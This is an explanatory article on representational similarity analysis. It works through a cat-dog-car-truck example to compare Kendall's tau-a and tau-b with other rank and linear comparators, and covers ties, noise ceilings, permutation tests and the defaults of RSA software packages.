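# Representational similarity analysis and Kendall's tau: comparing the geometry of neural networks with human and semantic structure

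## What representational similarity analysis measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by how each arranges the same set of items. Neuroscientists developed it to relate brain recordings to computer models and human judgments. Researchers now also use it to compare artificial neural networks with brains, with people's ratings and with each other. The analyst measures the distance between every pair of items in each system, then scores how well the two sets of distances agree. The score is often a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the distances.

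RSA compares distances between items because the two systems usually have no axes in common. An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units that compute numbers from the previous layer's output. When the network processes an item, such as a word or picture, every unit in a given layer takes a value. The list of those values is the item's activation vector in that layer, which RSA uses as the item's representation. A layer of 4,096 units gives 4,096 numbers per item, while a human rating scale gives one. The two can't be subtracted from each other, and there is no rule for deciding which of the 4,096 units should correspond to the scale.

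Comparing two brains presents the same difficulty. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, expected the fine detail of neural activity to be unique to each individual, like a fingerprint, even in regions that serve the same function. Comparing distances within each system avoids the matching problem. If cats lie near dogs and far from trucks in both the network and people's ratings, the two systems agree on those relationships, and one can measure the agreement without pairing any unit with any rating. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". The alternative is to map the units of one system to those of the other, which they note can be difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

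### Distances and dissimilarity matrices

Several formulas turn two vectors x and y into a distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)², where k runs over the units. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products xₖyₖ divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

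Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the two vectors across units. It equals the cosine distance between the vectors after subtracting each one's mean, and it also runs from 0 for perfect correlation through 1 for none to 2 for perfect anticorrelation. Subtracting the means matters when overall activity goes up or down. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) differ only by a constant, so their correlation distance is 0, while their cosine distance is 0.05 and their Euclidean distance is 17.3. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, name correlation distance as the measure that RSA studies use most.

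A dissimilarity matrix (abbreviated RDM in neuroscience) is a square table with the same items along both sides and the distance between each pair in the cells. With the distances above, the diagonal is all zeros because each item is at distance 0 from itself, and the half below the diagonal repeats the half above. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries for n items, or 6 for four items and 4,950 for a hundred.

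Take four items, cat, dog, car and truck. The reference space, meaning the external structure with which the analyst compares the network, is a single line with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the car at 6 and the truck at 8. One can think of the positions as average answers to the question of how machine-like each thing is. Distances on a line are plain differences, so the reference matrix is:

| Reference | cat | dog | car | truck |
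|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| **car** | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| **truck** | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The second matrix comes from an imaginary network layer and holds 1 minus the cosine for each pair of activation vectors:

| Network | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **dog** | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **car** | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 |
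| **truck** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |

In both the reference and the network, the two animals lie close together, the two vehicles lie close together, and cat and truck are the most distant pair. But the closest pair is cat and dog in the reference and car and truck in the network. Dog and car are also the closest of the four animal-vehicle pairs in the reference, but the second most distant of all six pairs in the network.

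### The three steps

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide the procedure into three steps. In the first, the analyst computes a dissimilarity matrix for each system and usually plots it, often with a two-dimensional map that places similar items near each other. Besides data from a brain or a network, the matrix can use people's similarity judgments, how often they confuse two items, or how long they take to tell them apart. A researcher can also construct a matrix from a hypothesis, for instance by giving every pair within a category a small value and every pair across categories a large one.

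In the second step, a statistic called a comparator scores the agreement between the two matrices as a single number. The analyst lists the upper triangle of each matrix in the same order of pairs, leaving out the diagonal because its zeros match in any two matrices and would inflate the score. For the running example, in the order cat-dog, cat-car, cat-truck, dog-car, dog-truck, car-truck, the reference gives (1, 6, 8, 5, 7, 2) and the network gives (0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.25). One list is in scale points and the other in cosines, so the score must not depend on the units. Pearson correlation meets that requirement, but it measures how closely the two lists follow a straight-line relation. Nili and colleagues see little reason to assume such a relation between a model and a brain measurement, and they recommend comparators that use only ranks.

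The third step is to test statistically whether the agreement exceeds what chance would produce, and whether one model agrees better than another. Textbook formulas for the significance of a correlation do not apply because they assume independent entries. The six entries here come from only four items, so changing one item's vector, such as the cat's, would change three of them. Analysts therefore usually recompute the score many times, shuffling the item labels or resampling the items each time.

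### Where the method came from

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman supplied the central idea in 1970, in a study of how people judge the shapes of US states. They held that the relations among mental representations should match the relations among the objects represented, even if no representation resembles its object. For example, whatever stands for a square in someone's head may be nothing like a square, but it should be more closely related to whatever stands for a rectangle than to whatever stands for the taste of a persimmon. They called this match of structure a second-order isomorphism. A first-order isomorphism would hold between each object and its own representation.

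Brain imaging researchers began using the idea in the late 1990s. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such analyses, describes how Shimon Edelman and colleagues mapped the patterns that object categories produced in human visual cortex. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The arrangement of the categories in the brain data closely resembled that in people's similarity judgments.

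The idea reached artificial networks at about the same time, through a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a network's internal state lies in its position relative to other states. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could then say when states in two networks have the same meaning, since the networks' spaces may differ in number of dimensions and in what each dimension stands for. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match if the distances do. To test this, they trained small networks to sort light spectra into five colour categories, using different numerical codes for the spectra in different networks. They then computed Euclidean distances between each network's hidden-layer vectors and correlated the distances across networks.

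Networks that shared an input code but started from different random weights correlated above 0.87. Distances among the binary-coded inputs correlated at only about 0.6 with distances among the inputs in two other codes, but after training, the hidden layers of networks using any of these three codes correlated above 0.8 with one another. Training on the same task had therefore made the internal arrangements more similar than the inputs were. A fourth code, which numbered the spectra in sequence, gave somewhat lower values. All of these networks had three hidden units. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied that number, and networks of different sizes still reached similar arrangements.

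Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, named the method and presented it as a common framework for brain measurement, behaviour and computational modelling. The method addresses what they called the correspondency problem, the need to specify which unit of a model corresponds to which voxel or neuron. They demonstrated the method on fMRI responses to pictures of objects, comparing early visual cortex and the fusiform face area (a region that responds strongly to faces) with models of widely varying complexity. The article has been cited over 3,300 times, according to *The topology of representational geometry*.

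### What leaves the matrix unchanged, and what alters it

Shuffling the units of a layer changes none of the distances, because every formula above sums over units. The size of the matrix depends only on the number of items, so a layer of 50 units and a layer of 5,000 both give a four-by-four matrix for four items. Rotating or reflecting the cloud of vectors about the origin preserves Euclidean and cosine distances. Shifting every vector by the same amount in the same direction preserves Euclidean distance but changes cosine distance, which depends on where the origin lies. Enlarging the cloud multiplies all Euclidean distances by the same factor, which doesn't affect a correlation between matrices.

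Correlation distance discards the direction in which all units rise by the same amount. A rotation that turns another direction into that one can therefore change the result.

Many other changes do alter the matrix, including some that seem harmless. For example, suppose a layer has two units, and the cat sits at (0, 0), the dog at (1, 0) and the car at (0, 2). The cat is nearer to the dog. Tripling the output of the first unit moves the dog to (3, 0), so the cat is now nearer to the car. The layer still carries the same information, but changing the weights of its features has reversed the order of the cat's distances to the dog and the car.

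Units with large variance produce the same effect without any intervention. Averaged over all pairs of items, the squared Euclidean distance equals twice the sum of the units' variances, so each unit's share of the average is its share of the total variance. In a layer with a thousand units of variance 1 and one unit of variance 1,000, that one unit accounts for half the average squared distance. A unit with a large constant value distorts the cosine distance. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at cosine distance 1, but if both gain a third unit with the value 10, the distance falls to about 0.01. Analysts sometimes rescale every unit to the same variance first, which is also a choice of weights and gives a nearly inactive unit as much influence as a highly active one.

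The choice of distance can change how the pairs rank, even when the vectors stay the same. If all vectors have length 1, squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cosine), so Euclidean and cosine distance rank the pairs identically. But suppose the cat's vector in the running example is ten times as long as the other three. The cosine distances do not change, and cat-dog remains the second-closest pair at 0.30. The Euclidean distance between cat and dog, however, is now 9.3, while dog and car, one of the most distant pairs by cosine at 0.80, are only 1.3 apart. In brain data, two items that hardly activate a region produce patterns that are mostly noise. Such patterns correlate at about 0, so their correlation distance is near 1, as if the region distinguished the items sharply. One remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean distance after a transformation that equalises the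 noise in all directions.

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds one vector per token, so an item that spans several tokens has several vectors. The analyst has to pool them, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. Averaging over the whole text includes the vectors of the tokens around the item, which can change the distances between items. For example, two words whose vectors are at right angles have a cosine distance of 1. Suppose each word follows the same carrier phrase, and every token in the phrase has the same vector, as long as the word vectors and at right angles to both. Averaging each word with one such token halves the distance to 0.5, and averaging it with three reduces the distance to 0.1. If some items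 take more tokens than others, the phrase has a different weight in each average, which can also change the order of the distances.

An RSA score depends on the layer, distance measure, pooling rule and set of items used, so two studies of the same network can report different scores and both be correct.

### How a linear probe differs

The usual alternative in work on neural networks is a linear probe, which neuroscientists call a linear decoder. It is a small model, ŷ = w·x + b, that predicts a property y of an item, such as whether it is an animal, from the activation vector x. The analyst fits the weights w and the constant b on some items and tests the predictions on others. Because the weights are fitted, a probe can give a large weight to a direction along which the activations vary little. In the two-unit example above, tripling the first unit's activation reverses the order of the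 distances, but dividing that unit's weight by three keeps the probe's predictions the same.

A property can be perfectly readable but contribute almost nothing to the distances. If a single unit with a thousandth of one per cent of the layer's variance separates animals from vehicles, a linear probe with enough clean data can detect the difference, but the dissimilarity matrix will look nearly the same with or without that unit. Kriegeskorte and Kievit make the converse point with sketches of ten imaginary arrangements of items from two categories. The categories are distinguishable in eight of them, though these arrangements look quite different from one another. In one, each category forms a tight clump. In another, the categories lie along parallel lines, with each item opposite a partner in the other category. A linear probe for the category would succeed on both, so only the distances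 distinguish the two arrangements.

They also report a case from real brains, in which Brouwer and Heeger could distinguish the fMRI patterns for different colours in V1, the first cortical area to receive visual input. The arrangement of those patterns did not match the arrangement of colours in human perception, although it did in V4, a later area. A decoding study of V1 alone would have shown that colour information is present but missed that it is arranged differently than in perception.

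*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes a linear decoder as revealing one projection of the cloud of points, roughly its shadow on a single axis. The full distance matrix, once the noise is equal in all directions, captures the information available in every linear projection. The score captures less of this information because a comparator reduces the matrix to one number. Each direction counts in proportion to how far it spreads the items, so a direction that is useful to a probe may barely affect the score.

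The choice between a probe and RSA depends on the claim. A probe gives more direct evidence that a later stage of processing could learn to extract some property, although Pohl and colleagues point out that its accuracy sets only a lower bound on the information present, since a linear model cannot pick up a nonlinear code. RSA is better suited to the claim that a system, as it stands, groups and separates things much as people do. It also has no weights to fit. With a hundred items and 4,096 units, a probe can usually reproduce any labelling of its training items, even a random one, so its accuracy is meaningful only on items held back from the fitting. Some analysts fit weights to the features before comparing the matrices, which gives RSA some of a probe's flexibility but also requires held-out items.

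## How Kendall's tau scores the agreement of two matrices

Kendall's tau measures how often two matrices agree on which of two dissimilarities is larger. The statistician Maurice Kendall introduced it in 1938 to compare two rankings of the same things, such as two judges' rankings of competitors. In RSA, each matrix gives a ranking of item pairs by dissimilarity. Each comparison takes two pairs, such as cat-dog and cat-car, and checks whether the same pair is more dissimilar in both matrices.

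### Concordant, discordant and tied comparisons

A comparison is concordant if the two dissimilarities have the same order in both matrices. In the running example, cat-dog is smaller than cat-car in both the reference (1 against 6) and the network (0.30 against 0.60). A comparison is discordant if the orders are opposite. For example, cat-dog is smaller than car-truck in the reference (1 against 2) but larger in the network (0.30 against 0.25). If the two dissimilarities are equal in at least one matrix, the comparison is tied and counts neither for nor against agreement.

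If m is the number of dissimilarities in each matrix, there are N = m(m − 1)/2 comparisons. Four items have six dissimilarities, which give 15 comparisons. Eighteen items have 153, which give 11,628, and a hundred items have 4,950, which give about 12.2 million.

Most of these comparisons involve four different items. With 18 items, 2,448 comparisons share an item (cat-dog and cat-car), while 9,180 do not (cat-dog and car-truck). Tau therefore depends heavily on whether distances in one part of the space are on the same scale as distances in another. A network could rank every item's neighbours exactly as people do and still get a lower tau, for instance because it places the animals closer together than the vehicles, while people do not.

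### The formulas

Let C be the number of concordant comparisons and D the number of discordant ones. Then

tau-a = (C − D) / N

The value is 1 if every comparison is concordant and −1 if every comparison is discordant. Ties pull it towards 0, because they add to N but not to C or D. In 1945 Kendall described a version that reduces the denominator to allow for this:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

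T₁ is the number of comparisons tied in the first matrix and T₂ the number tied in the second. Without ties, tau-a and tau-b are equal, so one can write tau for both.

Spearman's rho replaces each dissimilarity by its rank, from 1 for the smallest to m for the largest, and takes the Pearson correlation of the two lists of ranks. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

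rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (m³ − m)

where d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two matrices. Rho also has a version without an allowance for ties:

rho-a = 12ΣRS / (m³ − m) − 3(m + 1) / (m − 1)

Here R and S are a pair's ranks in the two matrices, again with averages for ties.

Rho-a is the average value of rho when all ties are broken at random. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the derivation. However the ties are broken, the ranks are always 1 to m, so their mean and spread are constant and the correlation's denominator is too. Only the numerator varies, and averaging it over the random tie-breaks replaces each tied value's rank with its average rank. Tau-a has the same interpretation, since a randomly broken tie is concordant half the time and discordant half the time, which adds nothing to C − D on average.

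Pearson, Spearman and tau-b are in fact one formula, as Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Advanced topics in RSA*, pointed out with reference to Kendall. For every comparison, let a be the difference between the two dissimilarities in one matrix and b the difference in the other. The score is then

Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²)

Pearson uses the actual differences, Spearman uses the differences in rank, and tau-b uses only the signs of the differences (+1, −1 or 0). A tie adds a zero to Σa², which makes the denominator smaller. Tau-a and rho-a keep the denominator that the matrices would have without ties.

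### The running example

The table lists the six pairs of items from the smallest dissimilarity in the reference to the largest.

| Pair | Reference | Network | Reference rank | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat-dog | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| car-truck | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| dog-car | 5 | 0.80 | 3 | 5 |
| cat-car | 6 | 0.60 | 4 | 3 |
| dog-truck | 7 | 0.70 | 5 | 4 |
| cat-truck | 8 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 |

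The rows are in reference order, so a comparison is discordant when a larger network rank appears above a smaller one. This happens three times, with 2 above 1 and 5 above both 3 and 4. The other 12 comparisons are concordant, so tau = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Two of the three discordant comparisons involve the dog-car pair, which the network places too far apart.

For rho, the rank differences are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 8, so rho = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The Pearson correlation of the raw dissimilarities is 0.90, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. The same two matrices get four different scores, so a score means little without the name of its comparator.

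### What ties do to the score

A cruder reference than the line only sorts the items into animals and vehicles. It gives the value 0 to the two pairs within a category (cat-dog and car-truck) and 1 to the four pairs that cross categories. Eight of the 15 comparisons are between a within-category pair and a cross-category pair. All eight are concordant, because the within-category pairs have the two smallest dissimilarities in the network (0.25 and 0.30). The other seven comparisons are tied in the reference.

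Tau-a is therefore 8/15 = 0.53. For tau-b the denominator shrinks from 15 to √((15 − 7) × 15) = 10.95, which raises the score to 0.73. The same calculation for the other comparators gives:

| Comparator | Line | Two categories |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| rho-a | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| tau-b | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Pearson | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The line scores higher under tau-a and rho-a, and the two categories score higher under the other three measures. The rankings differ because of the seven comparisons for which the categories make no prediction. The line gets four of these right and three wrong, a net gain of one. Tau-a divides by 15 for both references, so the line scores 9/15 and the categories score 8/15. Tau-b divides by a smaller number for the categories because they make fewer predictions, so the line would have to get at least five of the seven right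 to score higher.

Choosing between references with tau-b can therefore favor one that leaves pairs tied when their order is hard to predict. Kriegeskorte warns that tau-b, Spearman and even Pearson can rank a simplified model above the true one for this reason. Nili and colleagues support the warning with simulations and recommend tau-a whenever some models predict ties and others make more detailed predictions. Under tau-a, a reference with ties scores no better on average than one that orders the tied pairs at random.

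One argument for tau-b, though, is that the two-category matrix scores 1 when compared with itself, whereas under tau-a it scores only 0.53. According to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024), a paper on comparing search results, Kendall meant tau-a for measuring how accurately a ranking reproduces a standard one, and tau-b for measuring the agreement of two rankings when neither is the standard. Statisticians have traditionally treated a tie as missing information about which item really comes first. But *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which compares performance rankings of language models, uses tau-b on the grounds that a tie between two models can reflect a real equivalence.

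A category scheme in RSA is closer to the accuracy case, because the analyst usually wants to know how much of the network's geometry the scheme explains. The scheme can also be read as predicting that tied distances are equal, rather than leaving their order open. No rank statistic can test that prediction properly, because measured distances are almost never exactly equal and a scheme that correctly predicts near-equality gets no credit.

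The choice between tau-a and tau-b often makes no difference to the conclusion. If a researcher compares twelve layers of a network with one category scheme, and no layer has ties, tau-b is tau-a multiplied by the same constant for every layer, so both measures rank the layers in the same order. The choice matters when the reference matrices have different numbers of ties, or when a reader compares scores from different studies.

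Ties also limit how high a score can go. The network in the example agrees with every prediction that the two categories make, so 0.53 is the highest tau-a that any network without ties could reach on that reference. The limit falls as the categories get smaller, because a larger share of the pairs then crosses categories and ties. For a hundred items, the highest possible scores are:

| Category scheme | tau-a | tau-b | rho-a | rho |
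|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories of 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 10 categories of 10 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With ten equal categories, a tau-a of 0.15 is close to the maximum, even though it looks low. Human ratings create ties too. If one person rates 153 pairs on a seven-point scale and uses all seven points about equally often, no network can score above 0.86 in tau-a. Averaging over many raters removes most of these ties.

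### How to read a value

Without ties, the share of concordant comparisons is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.60 means that 80% of comparisons agree, which matches the 12 out of 15 above, and a tau of 0.26 means that 63% agree. Guessing would give 50%. With ties, the same formula applied to tau-a gives the share of agreement when each tie counts as half. For the two categories, eight of the 15 comparisons are concordant and seven are tied, so the share is (8 + 3.5)/15, or 77%.

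A tau is usually smaller than a Pearson or Spearman score for the same degree of agreement. The relation is exact for bivariate normal data, in which each quantity follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud. In that case

tau = (2/π) arcsin r

where r is the Pearson correlation. A similar formula, rho = (6/π) arcsin(r/2), holds for Spearman.

| Pearson r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
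|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

A tau of 0.26 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.40 and a rho of about 0.38. For weak agreement, rho is roughly one and a half times tau, so a network with a tau of 0.33 does not necessarily match people less well than another network with a rho of 0.45.

The conversion is only a rough guide for real matrices, because dissimilarities can't be negative in the usual measures, they often fall into clumps, and a category scheme has only two values. In the running example, the Pearson correlation of 0.90 predicts a tau of 0.71, but the actual tau is 0.60. Converting between tau and rho is somewhat more reliable than converting either to or from Pearson, because stretching the scale of the dissimilarities unevenly changes only Pearson. The tau of 0.60 predicts a rho of 0.80, and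 the actual rho is 0.77. When both matrices are available, computing the other statistic is safer than converting.

### What ranks discard

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* orders the comparators from strict to lenient by how much they require of the reference. The strictest would require it to predict the actual size of each dissimilarity. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so the predicted dissimilarities need only be proportional to the actual ones. Pearson correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every dissimilarity. Rank correlations require only the right order, even if the relation isn't linear.

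A rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the dissimilarities, as *Geometric Stability* (2026) proves for Spearman's rho. Squaring every value in the network's matrix leaves tau at 0.60 and rho at 0.77, but lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.90 to 0.87. The analyst therefore need not choose between a distance and its square, or between 1 minus the cosine and the angle. However, the score changes sign if one matrix holds similarities and the other dissimilarities.

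A drawback is that tau ignores magnitudes. Raising the network's cat-truck dissimilarity from 0.90 to 2, the largest possible cosine distance, has no effect on tau because the pair was already the most distant. Small gaps count as much as large ones. One of the three discordant comparisons in the example comes from a difference of 0.05 between cat-dog and car-truck, and it lowers tau as much as a reversal of 0.25 and 0.90 would. In a layer where most pairs are about equally far apart, noise can determine the order in a large share of the comparisons, making tau low even if the few big differences match the reference well.

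With few items, ranks can't distinguish clusters from a nearly even spread. The reference line has a wide gap between the animals and the vehicles. If the four positions were 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.3 instead of 0, 1, 6 and 8, that gap would almost disappear, but the six distances would stay in the same order. On a line, this order implies only that the cat-dog gap is the smallest of the three gaps between neighbours and the dog-car gap is the largest.

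### Why the order of many distances is still informative

With more items, the order of the distances quickly constrains the spacing more tightly. If we add a robot dog at position 2.5 on the original line, it is farther from the dog (1.5) than the cat is (1), and farther from the car (3.5) than from the cat (2.5). Its distance to the cat is the cat-dog gap plus its distance to the dog, which makes it more than twice the cat-dog gap. Its distance to the car is larger still. The dog-car distance is the sum of the robot's distances to the dog and the car, so it must be more than three times the cat-dog gap. With this one extra item, the order of the distances alone rules out the nearly even spacing.

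Shepard used this effect to develop nonmetric multidimensional scaling in 1962, eight years before his study with Chipman. The method uses only the order of the dissimilarities to search for an arrangement of points, in a chosen number of dimensions, whose distances follow that order. Joseph Kruskal gave it a firmer computational basis in 1964. For a hundred points in a plane, 200 coordinates have to satisfy about 12 million comparisons between distances, which tightly constrains the points' positions.

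Shepard argued in 1966 that, in the limit of many points, the order of the distances fixes the arrangement except for shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall size. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) explains that he simplified the problem by treating the items as a continuum rather than as separate points. Decades later, Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg gave conditions under which the result holds for finite sets of points as they grow and fill out a region of space. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) added a rate at which the remaining freedom in the arrangement shrinks. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) studies the corresponding question for points on a sphere, compared by cosine similarity.

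These results give only limited support for using ranks in RSA. They concern a perfect match of order, and a tau of 0.6 is far from that. They also assume that the number of dimensions stays small and fixed while the number of items grows. A network layer with 4,096 units can spread a hundred items over 99 dimensions, which is enough to allow any order of distances. One can place all the items equally far apart and then adjust each distance slightly to produce the chosen order. A layer with sharp clusters and a layer in which all distances lie within 1% of each other could therefore have a tau of 1. To test a claim about how strongly a network separates its categories, an analyst needs to look at the dissimilarities themselves or use a comparator that keeps their magnitudes.

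### Computing cost and software defaults

The number of comparisons grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of items, so counting them one by one becomes slow. A thousand items give 499,500 dissimilarities and about 125 billion comparisons. Faster algorithms avoid listing them all. SciPy's *kendalltau*, the function most Python users call, takes time proportional to m log m rather than m², where m is the number of dissimilarities.

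Tau takes longer to compute than rho, especially in significance tests that shuffle the items thousands of times. Shuffling moves the ranks around but does not change their values, so rho requires ranking the dissimilarities only once. Each shuffle then takes one multiplication and one addition per dissimilarity. Tau requires a new count of discordant comparisons after every shuffle.

Tau-a is also harder to use when the analyst wants the single matrix that agrees best with several people's matrices, which is a step in estimating how well any model could do. For rho-a, this matrix is the average of the ranked matrices. Finding it for tau-a is equivalent to an NP-hard method of combining voters' preference rankings, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, so analysts use the average ranks as an approximation. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*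 recommends rho-a over tau-a for these reasons, since both treat ties in the same way.

Software functions for Kendall's tau often return tau-b. Nili and colleagues noted that Matlab's function does this, and they included tau-a in their own toolbox. SciPy offers tau-b, its default, and tau-c, but not tau-a. Tau-c divides by a quantity based on the number of distinct values and would give the two-category reference a score of 0.89.

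Packages written for RSA differ from one another:

- rsatoolbox, a Python package from the group that proposed rho-a for RSA, uses cosine similarity unless the user chooses otherwise. Its option `kendall` gives tau-b, and users have to request `tau-a` or `rho-a` by those names. The documentation is inconsistent about the separate functions. The function reference describes `compare_kendall_tau` as tau-b, while the guide *Comparing RDMs* lists the same function under tau-a. Setting the method to `tau-a` avoids the ambiguity.
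- MNE-RSA, a package used with recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity, defaults to ordinary Spearman. Its option `kendall-tau-a` does give tau-a. Van Vliet and Eremin, in *Source code for mne_rsa.rsa*, adapted SciPy's function so that it divides by all comparisons.
- NeuroRA's *Representational Similarity Analysis (RSA)* page also lists Spearman as the default, with `kendall` as an option.

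A researcher who has only tau-b can recover tau-a by multiplying tau-b by √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))/N. For the two categories, that factor is 10.95/15 = 0.73, which converts a tau-b of 0.73 into a tau-a of 0.53. Rounding a computed reference before ranking it is also worthwhile, because two distances that should be equal can differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and the software will then treat the tie as a predicted difference.

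## Choosing and testing the statistic when the right answer is known

Real brain data can't show which comparator works best, because nobody knows the true geometry of a brain region. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true matrix, adds noise and checks whether the comparator can still identify it. Nili and colleagues tested their advice on ties this way. They started with fMRI responses to 92 pictures in human inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to objects. They combined the measured dissimilarity matrix with a category scheme and treated the result as the true matrix. In this matrix, animate and inanimate objects formed two clusters, faces formed a smaller cluster among the animate objects, and finer differences remained within the categories. They then generated 92 activity patterns that matched the matrix and added separate random noise for each of 12 simulated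 participants.

The candidates included the true matrix, several category schemes, models of simple image features and matrices from other brain data. Each candidate's score was its average correlation with the 12 noisy matrices. Under tau-a, the true matrix scored significantly higher than every other candidate, and a category scheme with some extra detail about the animate objects came second. Under Spearman's rho, two category schemes scored significantly higher than the true matrix. Adding participants would not have corrected this error, because rho's bias towards ties affects every participant's score in the same direction. Rho also favoured the category schemes in real data from four people, where the true model is unknown.

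### The noise ceiling

Even the true model can't score 1 against noisy data. The noise ceiling is the score we would expect the true model to reach, given the noise and the differences between people. Since the true model is unknown, analysts estimate an upper and a lower bound for it.

The upper bound is the score of the matrix that agrees best, on average, with all participants' matrices, so no model can score higher. This bound is too high because the best-fitting matrix also fits the participants' noise. For the lower bound, the analyst leaves out one participant, finds the best matrix for the others, and scores it against the participant left out. The analyst repeats this for every participant and averages the scores. The result is usually too low because a matrix based on a limited number of people is noisy.

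Suppose three people judge the four items from the running example. The table shows how each person ranks the six pairs, from most similar (1) to least similar (6), with the network's ranks below.

| | cat-dog | car-truck | dog-car | cat-car | dog-truck | cat-truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Network | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

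The average ranks put the pairs in the same order as Ana's. That order has a rho-a of 1 with Ana and 0.89 with each of the others, so the upper bound is 0.92. For the lower bound, the average of Ben and Cleo scores 1 against Ana, while Ben and Cleo each score 0.77 against the average of the other two, so the mean is 0.85. The network scores 0.77 with Ana, 0.77 with Ben and 0.43 with Cleo, an average of 0.66. This is below the ceiling, so a better model of these three people is possible. If the ceiling had been between 0.6 and 0.7, the data could not have shown that a better model was possible, and the next step would be to collect better data.

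A model can reach the noise ceiling without being correct. In Nili and colleagues' simulation, only the true matrix reached it under Kendall's tau-a, but the two category schemes also reached it under Spearman's correlation.

The best-fitting matrix under tau-a is hard to find, so Nili and colleagues used an iterative search. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, by Heiko Schütt and colleagues, uses the average ranks instead. These may score slightly below the best possible matrix, so the upper bound they give is not strict.

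A noise ceiling also requires several people's matrices or repeated measurements. A published table of average ratings gives only one matrix, so it can't show how much of the gap between a network's score and 1 comes from noise.

### Why the textbook p-value fails

Statistics software usually reports a p-value alongside tau, which is the probability of getting a tau at least as high if the two lists were unrelated. For six dissimilarities, the textbook calculation treats all 720 possible orders as equally likely. Of these, 49 give a tau of 0.60 or more, so the one-sided p-value for the running example is 0.07.

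That calculation ignores the dependence between entries, since each of the n items enters n − 1 dissimilarities.

*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) derives the size of this dependence for squared Euclidean distances. If every item has the same amount of independent noise and there are no true differences between items, two distances that share an item correlate at 0.25, and two that share none are uncorrelated. The difference between the cat and dog vectors contains equal parts of the cat's noise and the dog's, and the difference between the cat and car vectors contains equal parts of the cat's and the car's. Half the variance of each difference comes from the cat's noise, so the two differences correlate at 0.5. For normally distributed noise, squaring the differences also squares their correlation,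 which gives 0.25.

Even a correlation of 0.25 between distances that share an item greatly increases the variance of the average distance. With a hundred items, each distance shares an item with only 196 of the 4,949 others, but this is enough to make the variance 1 + 196 × 0.25 = 50 times what it would be if the distances were independent.

### The label permutation test

The standard remedy is to shuffle the items rather than the individual dissimilarities:

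1. Compute tau for the two matrices.
2. Shuffle the item labels of one matrix, moving rows and columns together. For example, the cat may receive all of the truck's distances.
3. Compute tau again, leaving the other matrix unchanged.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, or go through every possible relabelling if there are few items.
5. Take as the p-value the share of relabellings, including the original one, whose tau is at least as high as the original.

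Each relabelled matrix still describes a possible arrangement of items, with the same dependence between its entries. Shuffling the entries individually would destroy that dependence and repeat the textbook error of treating them as independent.

Four items have only 24 relabellings. In the running example, six of them give a tau of 0.60 and none gives more, so the p-value is 6/24 = 0.25, which is much weaker evidence than the textbook value of 0.07 suggested.

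The test needs enough items to produce a small p-value. Nili and colleagues consider seven the minimum, since six items allow only 720 relabellings. But their toolbox requires at least 20, because nobody had validated the procedures for very small sets.

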